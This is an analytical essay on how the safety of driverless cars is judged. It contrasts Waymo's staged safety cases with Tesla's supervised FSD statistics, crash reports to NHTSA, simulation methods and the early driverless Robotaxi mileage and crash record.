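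The criteria for driving hazards have to cover minor and severe outcomes, and conflicts caused by the car or by others. They also have to cover obeying traffic law, avoiding dangerous situations and escaping an imminent collision, both when everything works and when something has failed. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van. Engineers could measure how often the car stops in time across thousands of variations, then disable a sensor and measure again. A poor result with the disabled sensor might be tolerable in a supervised car because the human could brake, but a driverless car has to pass without human help.

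Waymo looks at individual events as well as overall rates, since a good average can hide one situation that the car always gets wrong. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) proposes a similar division and notes that measuring the overall rate requires data from the car's actual operation. A company therefore cannot complete this part of its safety case before launch. It has to predict how the car will perform, launch on a small scale and check whether the prediction was right.

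A safety case can also mislead, because the company that wants to launch the car usually writes it and may favour evidence that supports a launch. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge this risk and hope that openness about their method will reduce it, but their paper describes the method, not the safety case itself. Waymo (2025) later announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its safety-case programme. The auditors confirmed that Waymo's processes followed industry guidance, which does not show that its cars are safe.

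There is no agreed pass mark either. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), researchers asked developers at several companies how they decide they have tested enough. They described a mixture of safety measures, regulatory requirements, accumulated mileage and engineering judgement. One developer stressed how hard it is to know how much road testing is enough.

### Removing the human in stages

When Waymo enters a new area, people first drive its cars manually, according to Webb and colleagues. The system then drives with a trained operator behind the wheel, and Waymo removes the operator only after a formal review.

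While the operator is aboard, Waymo measures whether the car avoids crashes, completes its trips and obeys traffic rules. When the operator takes over, nobody knows what the car would have done next, so Waymo simulates the following moments as if the software had stayed in control, using models of how other people would have reacted. If the simulated car hits something, engineers estimate how serious the crash would have been. They then compare the car's predicted crash rates with those of human drivers in similar conditions. Webb and colleagues admit to a fair amount of uncertainty about both the modelled reactions and the human benchmark.

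Before removing the operator, Waymo must also show that the car can handle failures by itself. Remote staff can give it information, but the car must not depend on them for anything urgent or critical to safety. Driverless operation then begins on a small scale. In early 2020 Waymo was providing 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week in Arizona, only 5 to 10 per cent of them driverless. Staff monitor whether the cars perform as predicted, and on-call engineers can restrict all or part of the fleet. New software, a new vehicle or a significantly larger area requires another review.

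California added its own stages of approval. According to Waymo's filing with the state's Public Utilities Commission about its newest vehicle, the company received its first permission, for a pilot with drivers, in July 2019. It received two more in 2022, and the commission approved its driverless deployment in August 2023.

Waymo's history complicates its "false summit" argument. By September 2020 its system had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads, but only 74,000 of those, or about one in 270, were driverless. Waymo would reply that its operators were testing a system designed to drive alone. It had decided to aim for Level 4 because of its early tests of systems that relied on human intervention.

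Tesla took similar steps in Austin, where it began with safety monitors and then mixed a few unsupervised cars into the fleet. In an otherwise critical article, Electrek called this more responsible than what Musk had been promising and compared it with Waymo's approach. A gradual rollout limits the harm if a company removes the human too early, but it does not show that the timing was right.

### Tesla's reply

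In 2019 Musk called lidar "a fool's errand" and said that anyone relying on it was "doomed" (Fortune, 2025). Waymo's growth since then has proved that prediction wrong, but Tesla's objections to extra sensors still deserve an answer.

Musk has argued that lidar and radar make a car less safe when they disagree with its cameras. If radar detects an obstacle where the cameras show a clear road, the software has to decide which to trust. Trusting the radar could make the car brake hard for an overhead sign, while always trusting the cameras would make the radar pointless. This is a real problem, but the disagreement also warns that a sensor may be wrong, and a car with only cameras would not get that warning. Waymo's network combines data from all its sensors over time, so it can learn which are more reliable in which conditions. The dispute therefore depends on how well the combined system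 performs, and Thirumalai's account favours Waymo.

Tesla's other main argument is that people drive by sight. According to Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, Musk argued in 2021 that cameras and neural networks should be enough because humans drive with eyes and brains. This is a good reason to think that vision can support driving at a human level, but it does not show that Tesla's cameras and computer match human eyes and a human brain. People also crash in fog and glare, so a car meant to be much safer than they are would benefit from detecting things they cannot see. The low cost of Tesla's sensors, which one 2024 estimate put at $400 per car, strengthens its case.

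Tesla's best reply is that it now runs driverless cars on software derived from FSD. On an earnings call in summer 2026, Elluswamy said that the cars had driven 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents", and presented this as support for using only cameras. The service shows that work on driver assistance can lead to a driverless car, whether or not those miles show that the car is safe. Before Tesla operated any driverless cars, Koopman thought that an end-to-end approach was still many years from working, which now looks too pessimistic.

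But Waymo's narrower claim was that *simply* improving a driver-assistance system would not be enough, and Tesla did more than improve its software. It limited the service area, fitted an extra camera, arranged remote support and used safety monitors before removing them. Waymo also said that only a purpose-built system could reach maturity *safely*. Tesla's service shows that its cars can complete trips without a supervisor aboard, but not how often they would crash over many millions of miles. Waymo's argument about safety still stands, and to answer it Tesla would need a strong driverless record or a safety case that outsiders could examine.

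The "false summit" argument applies most strongly to Tesla's customers' cars, which still rely on a human to catch their mistakes. Tesla's robotaxis are at least gaining the driverless experience that Waymo considers irreplaceable. Waymo is still learning too. Its cars keep meeting situations they have no script for as the service expands to 15 US cities and beyond, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

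## What supervised miles can and cannot show

Tesla can use supervised miles to train its software or as evidence of safety. For training, it hardly matters who was responsible for the car, as long as the miles contain something the network has yet to learn. For safety evidence it matters a great deal, because a crash rate from supervised miles measures the software and the driver together, and Tesla's driverless cars have only the software.

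### How many miles a safety claim needs

Suppose cars crash at random, at an average rate of *r* crashes per mile. The chance that they cover *n* miles without a crash is

e^(−rn)

The longer the clean record, the less plausible a high crash rate becomes. Statisticians usually draw the line where this chance falls to 5 per cent, which happens when *rn* equals the natural logarithm of 20, or almost exactly 3. After *n* miles without a crash, one can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below

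3/n

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied this reasoning to road deaths. They used a US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Setting 3/n equal to that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance a self-driving fleet would have to cover without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

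Few companies could drive 275 million miles, but Tesla's customers cover that distance in about a week. Ten billion of their miles would be ample if those miles measured the right thing.

In July 2026 Tesla announced that its European customers had driven 41.9 million kilometres (26 million miles) on motorways with FSD (Supervised) without a major collision, meaning a crash violent enough to set off an airbag or similar device. Tesla called this 8.5 times as safe as manual driving, according to *特斯拉公布欧洲FSD最新安全数据* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家). By the 3/n rule, the true rate could still be as high as one major collision per 8.7 million miles, close to the rate of about one per 8.5 million motorway miles when Tesla's European customers drove manually in 2025. The 26 million miles are just enough to suggest an improvement, but far too few to show how large it is.

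### The crashes that drivers prevent

Let *f* be the rate at which the software's mistakes would cause crashes if nobody intervened, and let *c* be the share of those crashes that the driver prevents. The crash rate that Tesla observes, *s*, is then

s = f(1 − c)

and the rate for the software alone is

f = s / (1 − c)

In February 2026 Tesla reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion supervised miles in the United States and Canada, or one per 5.3 million miles, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. By July the figure was one collision per 5.5 million miles, compared with one per 2.2 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking. The formula shows what the July figure would imply for the software alone.

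| Share of crashes the driver prevents | Miles per major collision without the driver |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million |
| 60% | 2.2 million |
| 90% | 550,000 |
| 99% | 55,000 |

Tesla's record is compatible with every row. More supervised miles would make the 5.5 million figure more precise but would not show which row is right. If drivers prevent more than 60 per cent of the major collisions the software would otherwise have, the software alone would have more major collisions than people driving Teslas manually.

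One such save took place in Austin in July 2025, when the Robotaxi service still had safety monitors in its cars. Joe Tegtmeyer, a Tesla enthusiast, was riding in a car that tried to cross a railway line as a train approached, and the monitor stopped it. Hetzner (2025), in *‘Elon is gambling’*, quotes Tegtmeyer's account of the trip, which he still called almost perfect. A crash that a human prevents in this way does not appear in the crash statistics, and the miles around it count as safe.

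Tesla prepared its *Article 39* dashboard of safety evidence for its application to sell FSD (Supervised) in Europe. In it, Tesla attributes its low collision rates partly to the driver's ability to take over, and argues that judging the system only by how well it drives would be "a fundamental mischaracterization". That is a fair defence of a driver-assistance product, but it is also a reason not to use the same collision rates as evidence that a car is safe without a driver.

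The formula leaves several things out. Some crashes are another driver's fault and would happen whoever was in control, for example when someone runs into a Tesla waiting at a red light. If half of the major collisions are like this, a catch rate of 90 per cent implies one major collision per million driverless miles, not one per 550,000. Drivers may also cause crashes by taking over clumsily, in which case the software alone would do slightly better than the formula suggests. On the other hand, drivers can switch FSD off before a difficult stretch of road, so its recorded miles exclude some of the hardest driving. A robotaxi that stays within a small area it handles well would avoid some of those miles too. The catch rate is still the most important number to know, because these corrections could change the answer severalfold, while a catch rate of 99 per cent changes it a hundredfold.

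### How Tesla counts collisions

Tesla's collision figures come from reports that its cars send automatically after a crash. Tesla calls a crash *major* if it sets off an airbag or another restraint that works only once. It calls a crash *minor* if it changes the car's speed by at least 8 kilometres per hour within 150 milliseconds without setting off a restraint. Tesla counts crashes regardless of who was to blame. It attributes a crash to FSD if the system was active at any time in the five seconds before impact, so a crash still counts as an FSD crash if the driver grabs the wheel at the last moment.

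The most detailed figures are in the *Article 39* dashboard. They cover North America from January to October 2025 and include only cars with the newer AI4 computer. Tesla and RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, spent several months auditing the data for duplicates and crashes assigned to the wrong group. The cars had 382 major collisions in 1.91 billion FSD miles, or one per 5 million miles.

| Road type | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | Million miles per major collision, FSD | Million miles per major collision, manual |
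|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 63% | 46% | 8.5 | 4.7 |
| Main roads | 11% | 10% | 6.9 | 2.2 |
| Town roads | 22% | 33% | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Local streets | 4% | 11% | 1.7 | 1.0 |

The figures for manual driving are for Teslas with active safety features. FSD did better on every type of road, by margins too large to be due to chance.

But the table also shows why a single overall figure can mislead. Drivers use FSD disproportionately on motorways, where crashes are rare with or without it. Across all roads, FSD appears to be 2.5 times as safe as manual driving. If FSD were used on the same mix of roads as manual driving, and its crash rate on each type of road stayed the same, that figure would fall to about 1.9.

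Tesla's best-known claims instead use the average American driver as the comparison. Tesla calculates this average by dividing total miles driven in the United States by the number of vehicles in crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. It chose tow-away crashes because they are closest in severity to crashes that set off an airbag. The federal data does not separate motorways from other roads the way Tesla's does, so Tesla splits the national average using the proportions it sees in its own manually driven cars. It estimates the national rate of minor collisions in a similar way.

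In November 2025 Tesla used these methods to claim "7x fewer major collisions". By June 2026 it was claiming that FSD was ten times safer than humans, and senators were asking for proof (Carscoops, *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*, 2026). Senator Markey's office wrote to NHTSA of "a distorted picture of FSD safety".

### Objections to the comparison

The letter cites Philip Koopman, who examined the November claims in detail. He first objected that they compared Teslas with much older cars. The average American car is more than 12 years old and lacks safety features that new cars have, so almost any new car would look safer by comparison. To find out what FSD adds, Koopman (2025), in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, compared Teslas using it with Teslas driven manually with active safety features. On motorways, Teslas using FSD travelled 8.9 million miles between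 major collisions, and those driven manually travelled 5 million. FSD's advantage was therefore a factor of 1.8, compared with 5.9 against the national average.

Tesla largely accepts this point. It calls the comparison within its own fleet "the most direct and statistically valid" and says the national average only reinforces it. Tesla's data and its critics' figures therefore roughly match, putting the gap at a little under two to one, but Tesla and its critics disagree about what causes it.

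Part of the gap could come from drivers choosing when to use FSD. Bright sun can also make the system switch off, and because driving into low sun is dangerous for people too, some risky miles are counted as manual driving. Tesla concedes that its fleet comparisons don't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the manoeuvre, and that they show an association, not a cause. This seriously weakens them as evidence for a safety claim. The type of road is only a rough guide to difficulty, because the same street is much harder to drive at night in the rain.

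The drivers may differ as well. Koopman notes that Tesla's miles at the time averaged only about 2,200 per equipped car, which suggests that many owners used FSD rarely or never. Those who do use it may be older, richer or more careful. One of Tesla's studies partly addresses this by including only cars whose owners had enabled FSD. In about seven weeks, these cars had 8 minor collisions in 163 million motorway lane changes with FSD, against 528 in 106 million manual ones. The manual rate was about 100 times higher, and the type of owner cannot explain the difference. But a driver who takes over in the middle of an awkward lane change may turn it into a manual one, which would make FSD look safer than it is.

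Koopman also objects that the national average includes vehicles towed after crashes in which no airbag went off, whereas Tesla's count of major collisions excludes them, which makes FSD look better. A very violent crash can also destroy the equipment that reports it, and Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla said it had received no data. But Tesla points out that about 60 per cent of crashes causing only property damage, and 32 per cent of those causing injury, are never reported to the police. The national average is therefore too low, which makes human drivers look safer than they are.

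The five-second rule is harder to judge. NHTSA requires companies to report a crash if a driver-assistance system was active within 30 seconds of impact, and Koopman argues that a surprised driver can need much longer than five seconds to respond. A 30-second window would include more crashes that FSD led to, but also some unrelated to it, such as a scrape in a car park after the driver switched it off. Tesla could settle this by publishing results for both windows.

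Koopman points out that Tesla treats its oldest cars, which have no active safety features, as a good stand-in for the average American car. Yet on roads other than motorways they went 776,000 miles between major collisions, about 50 per cent farther than the 505,000 Tesla estimates for the average car. Either Tesla owners are safer drivers, or they drive in safer places, or Tesla's system misses crashes that the national data includes. In each case, part of the advantage Tesla reports for FSD comes from something other than FSD.

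Tesla's figures are reasonable evidence that drivers using FSD have fewer serious crashes than drivers who aren't, though how much of the difference FSD causes remains uncertain. The figures do not separate the software's performance from the driver's. Koopman concluded that the report supports no useful conclusion about FSD's safety, but that probably goes too far now that Tesla has published a breakdown by road type and RDW has audited it.

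### Crash reports and growing mileage

Outsiders can also consult the crash reports that companies must send to NHTSA under its Standing General Order. According to *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026), Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 of these for its driver-assistance systems, about 85 per cent of the industry's total. The reports cover both FSD and Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system.

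In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, the pseudonymous analyst Motorhead (2026) counted 414 airbag-deployment crashes on roads other than motorways between January and September 2026, up 186 per cent on a year earlier, and 536 on motorways, up 160 per cent. Motorhead concluded that crashes were growing faster than mileage.

Tesla's mileage totals do not clearly support that conclusion. According to Teslarati (2026), customers drove 2.25 billion miles with FSD in 2024 and 4.25 billion in 2025. Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Safety Report* (2025) put the daily average at 11 million miles in the second quarter of 2025 and 14.1 million in the third. Together with Tesla's later totals, these figures imply about 3 billion miles in the first nine months of 2025 and about 8 billion in the same months of 2026. Mileage and airbag crashes on all roads combined both grew by a factor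 of about 2.7.

This comparison sets worldwide mileage against American crash reports, and Tesla launched FSD in several other countries during this period. If American mileage grew more slowly than the total, the American crash rate may have risen after all. The crash reports also include crashes on Autopilot, whose miles are not in the FSD total.

Motorhead notes that the non-motorway share of FSD miles rose from 36 per cent in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42 per cent in its October 2026 report. At the 2025 crash rates, that shift alone would shorten the average distance between major collisions by about 6 per cent. The distance Tesla published instead increased slightly between February and July 2026, which suggests that the software improved modestly.

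The rate of major collisions with FSD on motorways also rose, by 17 per cent between 2024 and 2025. Tesla gives a similar answer, that the 2024 figure rested on only 29 crashes, so the increase could easily be chance. The statistics support this, but on town roads the rate fell by 43 per cent, which is very unlikely to be chance.

*Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) gives a record 236 reported crashes for July 2026, four of them fatal. Customers were by then driving more than a billion miles a month with FSD, so four fatal crashes would be well below the national rate. That is weak evidence in Tesla's favour, because the cars are new, most of the miles are on motorways, some are abroad and a human was supervising throughout.

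Tesla's secrecy is a more lasting problem. Lambert found that Tesla withholds the description of the crash in 99.9 per cent of its reports, along with the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved area. Tesla classes all this as confidential business information, but GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of their descriptions. Lambert has had to identify fatal crashes by matching the time and place in Tesla's reports with local news. Without the descriptions, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can work out how many crashes began with a software mistake, which is needed to estimate *f*.

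### What disengagements add

Crash statistics leave out the crashes that drivers prevent, so the obvious place to look for them is the record of disengagements, when a driver takes over or the software gives up control. Tesla collects this data but does not share it. The best public substitute is the FSD Community Tracker, where volunteers log problems as they drive. In July 2025 it showed a critical disengagement about every 340 miles on version 13.2.9, according to Hetzner. Musk has cited the tracker as evidence of progress, and a Volkswagen executive has praised it.

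Many critical disengagements would have ended harmlessly without the driver's intervention, perhaps because another driver braked or the car ran an empty junction. The share that would have ended in a major collision is unknown, and any estimate of how safe the software is without a driver depends almost entirely on it. If the share is one in 100, the software alone would have a major collision every 34,000 miles, and drivers are preventing over 99 per cent of them. If it is one in 10,000, the software would go 3.4 million miles between major collisions, which is better than Teslas driven manually. The tracker's data are consistent with either share. Its volunteers are also enthusiasts who decide for themselves what is critical, and version 13 is now out of date.

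Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard contains a more controlled count, though Tesla presents it as a success. Between June and November 2025, trained drivers repeatedly drove set routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen with FSD engaged. Tesla chose routes with many difficult features and had not trained the software on those routes. Each junction, crossing or roundabout was a separate test, and the car failed if the driver had to intervene to keep it safe or legal. The cars passed 99 per cent of about 233,000 tests, and Tesla recorded no safety-critical events.

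The remaining 1 per cent amounts to about 2,270 failures in roughly 14,000 miles, or one every six miles. Some may be double-counted, since one intervention could count as a failure at both a junction and its traffic light. Many were probably minor. The car failed 7 per cent of its tests at stop signs and a similar share of its tests on keeping out of bus lanes. But traffic lights accounted for the most failures, 846, and a car that handles a red light wrongly can kill someone. There were no safety-critical events, but the car had a professional driver ready to intervene, and a driverless car would have had to handle the same situations without one.

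### New software and less attentive drivers

All these figures describe software that Tesla keeps replacing. The 2025 collision data mostly predates version 14, and by July 2026 Tesla was testing an early version 15 in its Robotaxi cars, according to IT Home. Strictly, each new version resets *n* in the 3/n rule to zero. An update that corrects one fault may leave the rest of the driving almost unchanged, in which case the old evidence keeps some of its value. This is harder to assume with an end-to-end network, because retraining can change the car's behaviour in situations the engineers didn't mean to affect.

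The reset matters much more for driverless operation than for supervised driving. Once a new version is running across the supervised fleet, Tesla needs only days to collect hundreds of millions of miles with it. The driverless fleet is tiny, so most of the evidence for its software has to come from somewhere else.

Drivers tend to pay less attention as the software becomes more reliable, an effect psychologists call *automation complacency*. A driver who has to correct the car every few miles stays alert, but one who has not touched the wheel for a month may notice a mistake too late. In the formula, *c* therefore falls as *f* falls.

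A trend in supervised crashes is a poor guide to whether the software is getting closer to driving alone, because the crash rate also depends on how many collisions drivers prevent. Suppose an early version would cause a major collision every 55,000 miles and drivers prevent 99 per cent of them. Engineers then make the software ten times better, so that it would cause one every 550,000 miles, but drivers relax and prevent only 90 per cent. The published figure would be one major collision per 5.5 million miles in both cases. Better driver monitoring, meanwhile, would reduce collisions even if the software stayed the same.

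Tesla argues that its drivers do stay attentive. A cabin camera tracks where they look, and the car warns them if they look away too long. In two months of North American driving in late 2025, only 2.5 per cent of FSD's lane changes came within seven seconds after such a warning. On motorways, drivers showed signs of fatigue a third as often per mile with FSD as when driving manually. In Europe, drivers using FSD were more likely than manual drivers to check a mirror, window or screen before a lane change to the left (92 against 91 per cent) or right (92 against 81 per cent).

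However, the European drivers were Tesla's own trained staff. Tesla says that people without this training behaved similarly on demonstration drives, but these are too short for anyone to grow complacent. Drivers can also look in the right direction without being ready to act. In 2.5 per cent of 513 million lane changes, or about 13 million in two months, the car had just warned an inattentive driver or asked for hands on the wheel. Koopman adds that there are many anecdotes of drunk drivers relying on FSD to get home. A convincing study would follow ordinary owners for months and measure how quickly they react when the software makes a mistake.

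### Simulation as a partial remedy

Like Waymo, Tesla replays takeovers in simulation. If Tesla published how many of those replays end in a collision, outsiders could estimate the catch rate directly, though the estimate would depend on Tesla's simulator.

Simulation can also deal with the rarity of crashes. Liu and colleagues generated the unusually dangerous traffic for their Autoware tests with a program called TeraSim. In *TeraSim*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2025) explain that each kind of dangerous behaviour has a trigger, an action and a probability. For example, a simulated driver might come within 20 metres of a car that is travelling at least 5 metres per second more slowly and then, with a small probability, fail to brake. A learning algorithm raises that probability when doing so is most likely to reveal a weakness in the car under test. Sun and colleagues report that this speeds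 up the measurement of crash rates by 1,000 to 100,000 times. At the lower figure, 275 million miles of testing would shrink to 275,000.

The accuracy of the result depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. In their second paper on the method, Liu and colleagues tested that realism by simulating human drivers and comparing their crashes with five years of real crashes in Michigan. The simulation produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in reality, with a similar mix of crash types. This is a close match, and few developers have published anything comparable.

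But the researchers had calibrated the simulated traffic to crashes between human drivers, who may behave differently around a robotaxi that brakes unexpectedly or stops in a lane. The simulation copied the streets of one test site with a speed limit of 30 miles per hour, in daylight and good weather, so the match is little evidence of how accurate it would be for a motorway at night in the rain. A simulator for a camera-only car would also have to reproduce glare, dirt on the lens and fog well enough to cause the same errors as in real driving. Outsiders could not run such a test without access to Tesla's software. Even with access, someone would have to check the predicted crash rate against crashes in cars with no driver to prevent them.

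## How Tesla's driverless cars have performed

Driverless miles lack the main flaw of supervised miles as evidence of the software's safety, which is that a person can take over and prevent a crash the software would not have avoided. Tesla had very few driverless miles until the summer of 2026, but the total has grown fast since then, and in October Tesla began publishing a safety report on them.

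### The growth in mileage

On 22 July 2026, Tesla said its cars had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles in six cities, according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. On 3 September it announced that it had passed one million. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) describes these as miles without safety monitors in the cars. Tesla's first Robotaxi safety report put the total at 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) by 18 October, according to a machine-written news summary, DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026). By 2 December Tesla claimed more than 10 million miles.

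| Date in 2026 | Total miles | Average per day since the previous total |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | 380,000 | |
| 3 September | 1 million | 14,000 |
| 18 October | 3.1 million | 47,000 |
| 2 December | 10 million | 153,000 |

Tesla called the first two totals "unsupervised" but the last one "autonomous". Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, noted that the company had not said whether the last total included supervised rides or road testing. The Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻, in *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务累计里程已超1000万英里* (2026), calls the miles driverless, but the Chinese term can also mean autonomous driving in general.

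Tesla's daily averages suggest that the total leaves out supervised miles. *特斯拉Robotaxi车队累计行驶里程超1609万公里* (常岩CY, 2026) reported that the fleet's average rose from 129,713 kilometres (about 80,600 miles) a day in mid-October to 370,793 kilometres (about 230,400 miles) in early December. The October average almost exactly matches the mileage of the cars without monitors, which drove 558,000 miles in the week ending 18 October, or 79,700 a day, according to *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* (Lambert, 2026). If the daily average then rose steadily to 230,400 miles, the fleet would have added about 7 million miles by 2 December. Together with the 3.1 million it already had, that makes 10.1 million.

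Counting supervised rides would have pushed the total well past that. By the end of June, Tesla's robotaxis had driven 2.4 million paid miles, according to the accessories seller Basenor's *Tesla Robotaxi Miles* (2026), and at most about 380,000 of those can have been driverless. If Tesla had counted the other 2 million, it would probably have reached 10 million miles over a week earlier. This assumes that mileage rose steadily, and Tesla has not confirmed what it counted.

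It is similarly unclear whether the October total counts only driverless miles, because DoNews lists California among the areas the total covers, and Tesla's rides there have a human driver. But the driverless cars alone would have reached about that total, 3.1 million miles, given their total in early September and their weekly mileage in October. Tesla may have listed every state where its ride-hailing service operates.

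Kothari points out that Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles. The contrast in driverless miles is even greater, since Waymo drove nearly all of its early miles with an operator behind the wheel. But Tesla started much later, when computers and training methods were far better. Fast growth also doesn't show that a company's cars are safe, only that the company is confident in them.

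### What Tesla has reported to the regulator

The Standing General Order requires Tesla to tell NHTSA about crashes involving its robotaxis, including many too minor to involve the police. Motorhead counted 43 such crashes between July 2025 and September 2026, 19 with a safety monitor aboard and 24 without.

Tesla began removing the monitors in January 2026, but the first driverless crashes in the filings date from May. On an April earnings call, Elluswamy said that the unsupervised fleet had had "zero incidents" and that the federal filings confirmed this, according to Tesla North's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Have Never Had an Accident* (2026). By July he was claiming "zero notable incidents", and he said that in the incidents on file, other road users had hit Tesla's stationary cars.

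The newsletter EVwire summarised two crashes that Tesla reported that summer, and no driving system could have done much about either. In Austin, a robotaxi was waiting at a red light when an SUV changed lanes, collided with another car and then struck the Tesla's side. In Dallas, a human driver hit a parked robotaxi. Neither Tesla had a passenger, and nobody was hurt.

It fits some of the other crashes less well. Tesla's robotaxis have hit poles and dumpsters (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*), and in a few cases a remote employee was driving. These are mostly minor scrapes, but a human in the driver's seat would usually prevent such mistakes.

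The filings don't show driverless crashes becoming more frequent per mile as the service grew, although Motorhead argues that robotaxi crashes, too, are increasing faster than mileage. The driverless cars had three crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. By the end of July they had driven a little under half a million miles, or about one crash per 50,000 miles. In August and September they drove roughly another 1.5 million miles and had 15 crashes, or one per 100,000. With so few crashes, the improvement could be chance, and Tesla may yet add to the September reports.

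The cars with monitors provide another rough comparison. They had their first 14 crashes in about 800,000 paid miles, or one per 57,000 miles, while the driverless cars averaged about one per 83,000 through September. The first figure leaves out miles driven without a paying passenger, so the true rates may have been much the same. The software also changed between the two periods. Still, if the monitors had been preventing many minor crashes, the crash rate should have risen noticeably without them, and it did not.

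### The Cybercab's crashes

Loynds reports eight crashes involving Cybercabs in the two months after the car entered service. Four of the cars were driverless, all in Austin. Human drivers were supervising the others, which had steering wheels and pedals, in Austin, Tampa, Philadelphia and Lehi, Utah.

The low-speed crashes had varied causes. One Cybercab hit a pothole at 5 mph, another was hit by a car in a car park, and a third was rear-ended in traffic. In another crash, a Tesla crossed a pavement, where people walk, and drove off the kerb at 3 mph. This had no serious consequences, but the car had misjudged where the road was. That is stronger evidence of how well the cars drive than several crashes in which someone else ran into a Tesla.

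In two of the faster crashes, a Cybercab hit an SUV at 11 mph in Lehi and another collided with a car at 53 mph. The filing lists the injuries from the second crash as "unknown". Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish report on the same crashes, reports that none of the four driverless cars was going faster than about 8 kilometres per hour (5 mph), so both of these Cybercabs must have been supervised.

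The eight crashes do not give a crash rate, because Tesla's totals do not separate the Cybercab's miles from the Model Y's. Dividing eight by the driverless mileage would also mix two groups of cars, because the supervised cars' miles do not belong in that total.

### Zero injuries or one

According to DoNews, Tesla claimed in its October report that its cars had driven 3.1 million miles without injuring anyone, deploying an airbag or hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Tesla used police data to estimate that human drivers would have had nine crashes with injuries and four with airbag deployments over the same distance.

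But Motorhead counts one driverless crash before the end of September that put somebody in hospital. Tesla's report runs to 18 October, so it should include that crash. Who was at fault shouldn't matter, because a claim that nobody was injured covers every crash.

The disagreement may be about whether the car was driverless. Loynds describes a 5 mph Cybercab crash in Austin that caused a "minor" injury and involved a hospital. This may be the crash Motorhead counted. However, Webtekno reports that both of the Cybercab's injury crashes happened during high-speed tests with a driver aboard. If Webtekno is right, Tesla had good reason to leave them out of a driverless record, and Motorhead either misclassified one of them or counted a Model Y crash.

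The crashes are hard to sort because companies fill in NHTSA's form differently. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a study of crashes involving automated driving systems (ADS), found that Waymo enters "None" as the driver of a driverless car, while its former rival Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who counted only crashes marked "None" would be left almost entirely with Waymo's. Motorhead found that Tesla did not mark a remote operator in two reports whose descriptions showed that one was driving. Tesla may also exclude such crashes from its safety report on the grounds that its software was not in control, although it told NHTSA that the system was engaged.

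Another possibility is that Tesla learned of the injury late. In July 2025 Tesla reported a robotaxi crash without mentioning any injury, and five months later it amended the crash report to add minor injuries and hospital treatment, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026). A passenger who feels fine at the roadside may see a doctor the next day and not contact a lawyer until a month later. Tesla's cars had driven about two-thirds of their 3.1 million miles in the seven weeks before the report, so Tesla may not yet have known about some injuries from that period.

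Tesla could settle the matter by listing the crashes behind its report with their NHTSA reference numbers. It has already become somewhat more open. In February, EVXL found that Tesla had blacked out every description of a robotaxi crash, but by November Motorhead could read and compare several of the descriptions.

### Whether the result could be luck

One injury crash more or less makes little difference to the statistics if Tesla's estimate for human drivers is right. If *μ* is the expected number of crashes, the chance of having none is e^(−μ), as in the 3/n rule, and the chance of having no more than one is

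(1 + μ)e^(−μ)

If nine were expected, the chance of none would be about one in 8,000, and the chance of no more than one would be about one in 800. Luck is a poor explanation for either result. The more important question is whether nine was the right number to expect.

| Injury crashes expected of human drivers | Chance of none | Chance of one at most |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 1.7% |
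| 3 | 5% | 20% |

Nine injury crashes in 3.1 million miles is one per 344,000 miles. EVXL, citing NHTSA, reports that human drivers have one police-reported crash of any kind per 500,000 miles. The two figures at first seem incompatible, because people cannot have injury crashes more often than they have crashes overall.

Part of the gap comes from differences in how crashes are counted. The country has one crash per 500,000 miles driven, but because most crashes involve two vehicles, the average vehicle is in one nearly twice as often. At that rate, 3.1 million miles of driving would involve about 11 crashes. If three in ten of them injure somebody, the expected number of injury crashes is about three, not nine. Having no injury crashes over that distance would still be fairly impressive, though having one would be unremarkable.

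The national average is a poor benchmark for a robotaxi because it includes long motorway journeys, where crashes are rare, while a taxi spends most of its time at junctions and among parked cars. In Tesla's own data, people driving its cars manually had major collisions 3.6 times as often per mile on town roads as on motorways. A city benchmark should therefore be well above the national one, and a figure of nine is believable.

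Other adjustments would lower the benchmark. When DoNews summarised the report, Tesla's service ran from six in the morning until midnight, so its cars weren't running during the hours when drunk drivers are most common. They also don't drive in heavy rain or on ice. A fair benchmark would cover the same streets at the same hours and in the same weather.

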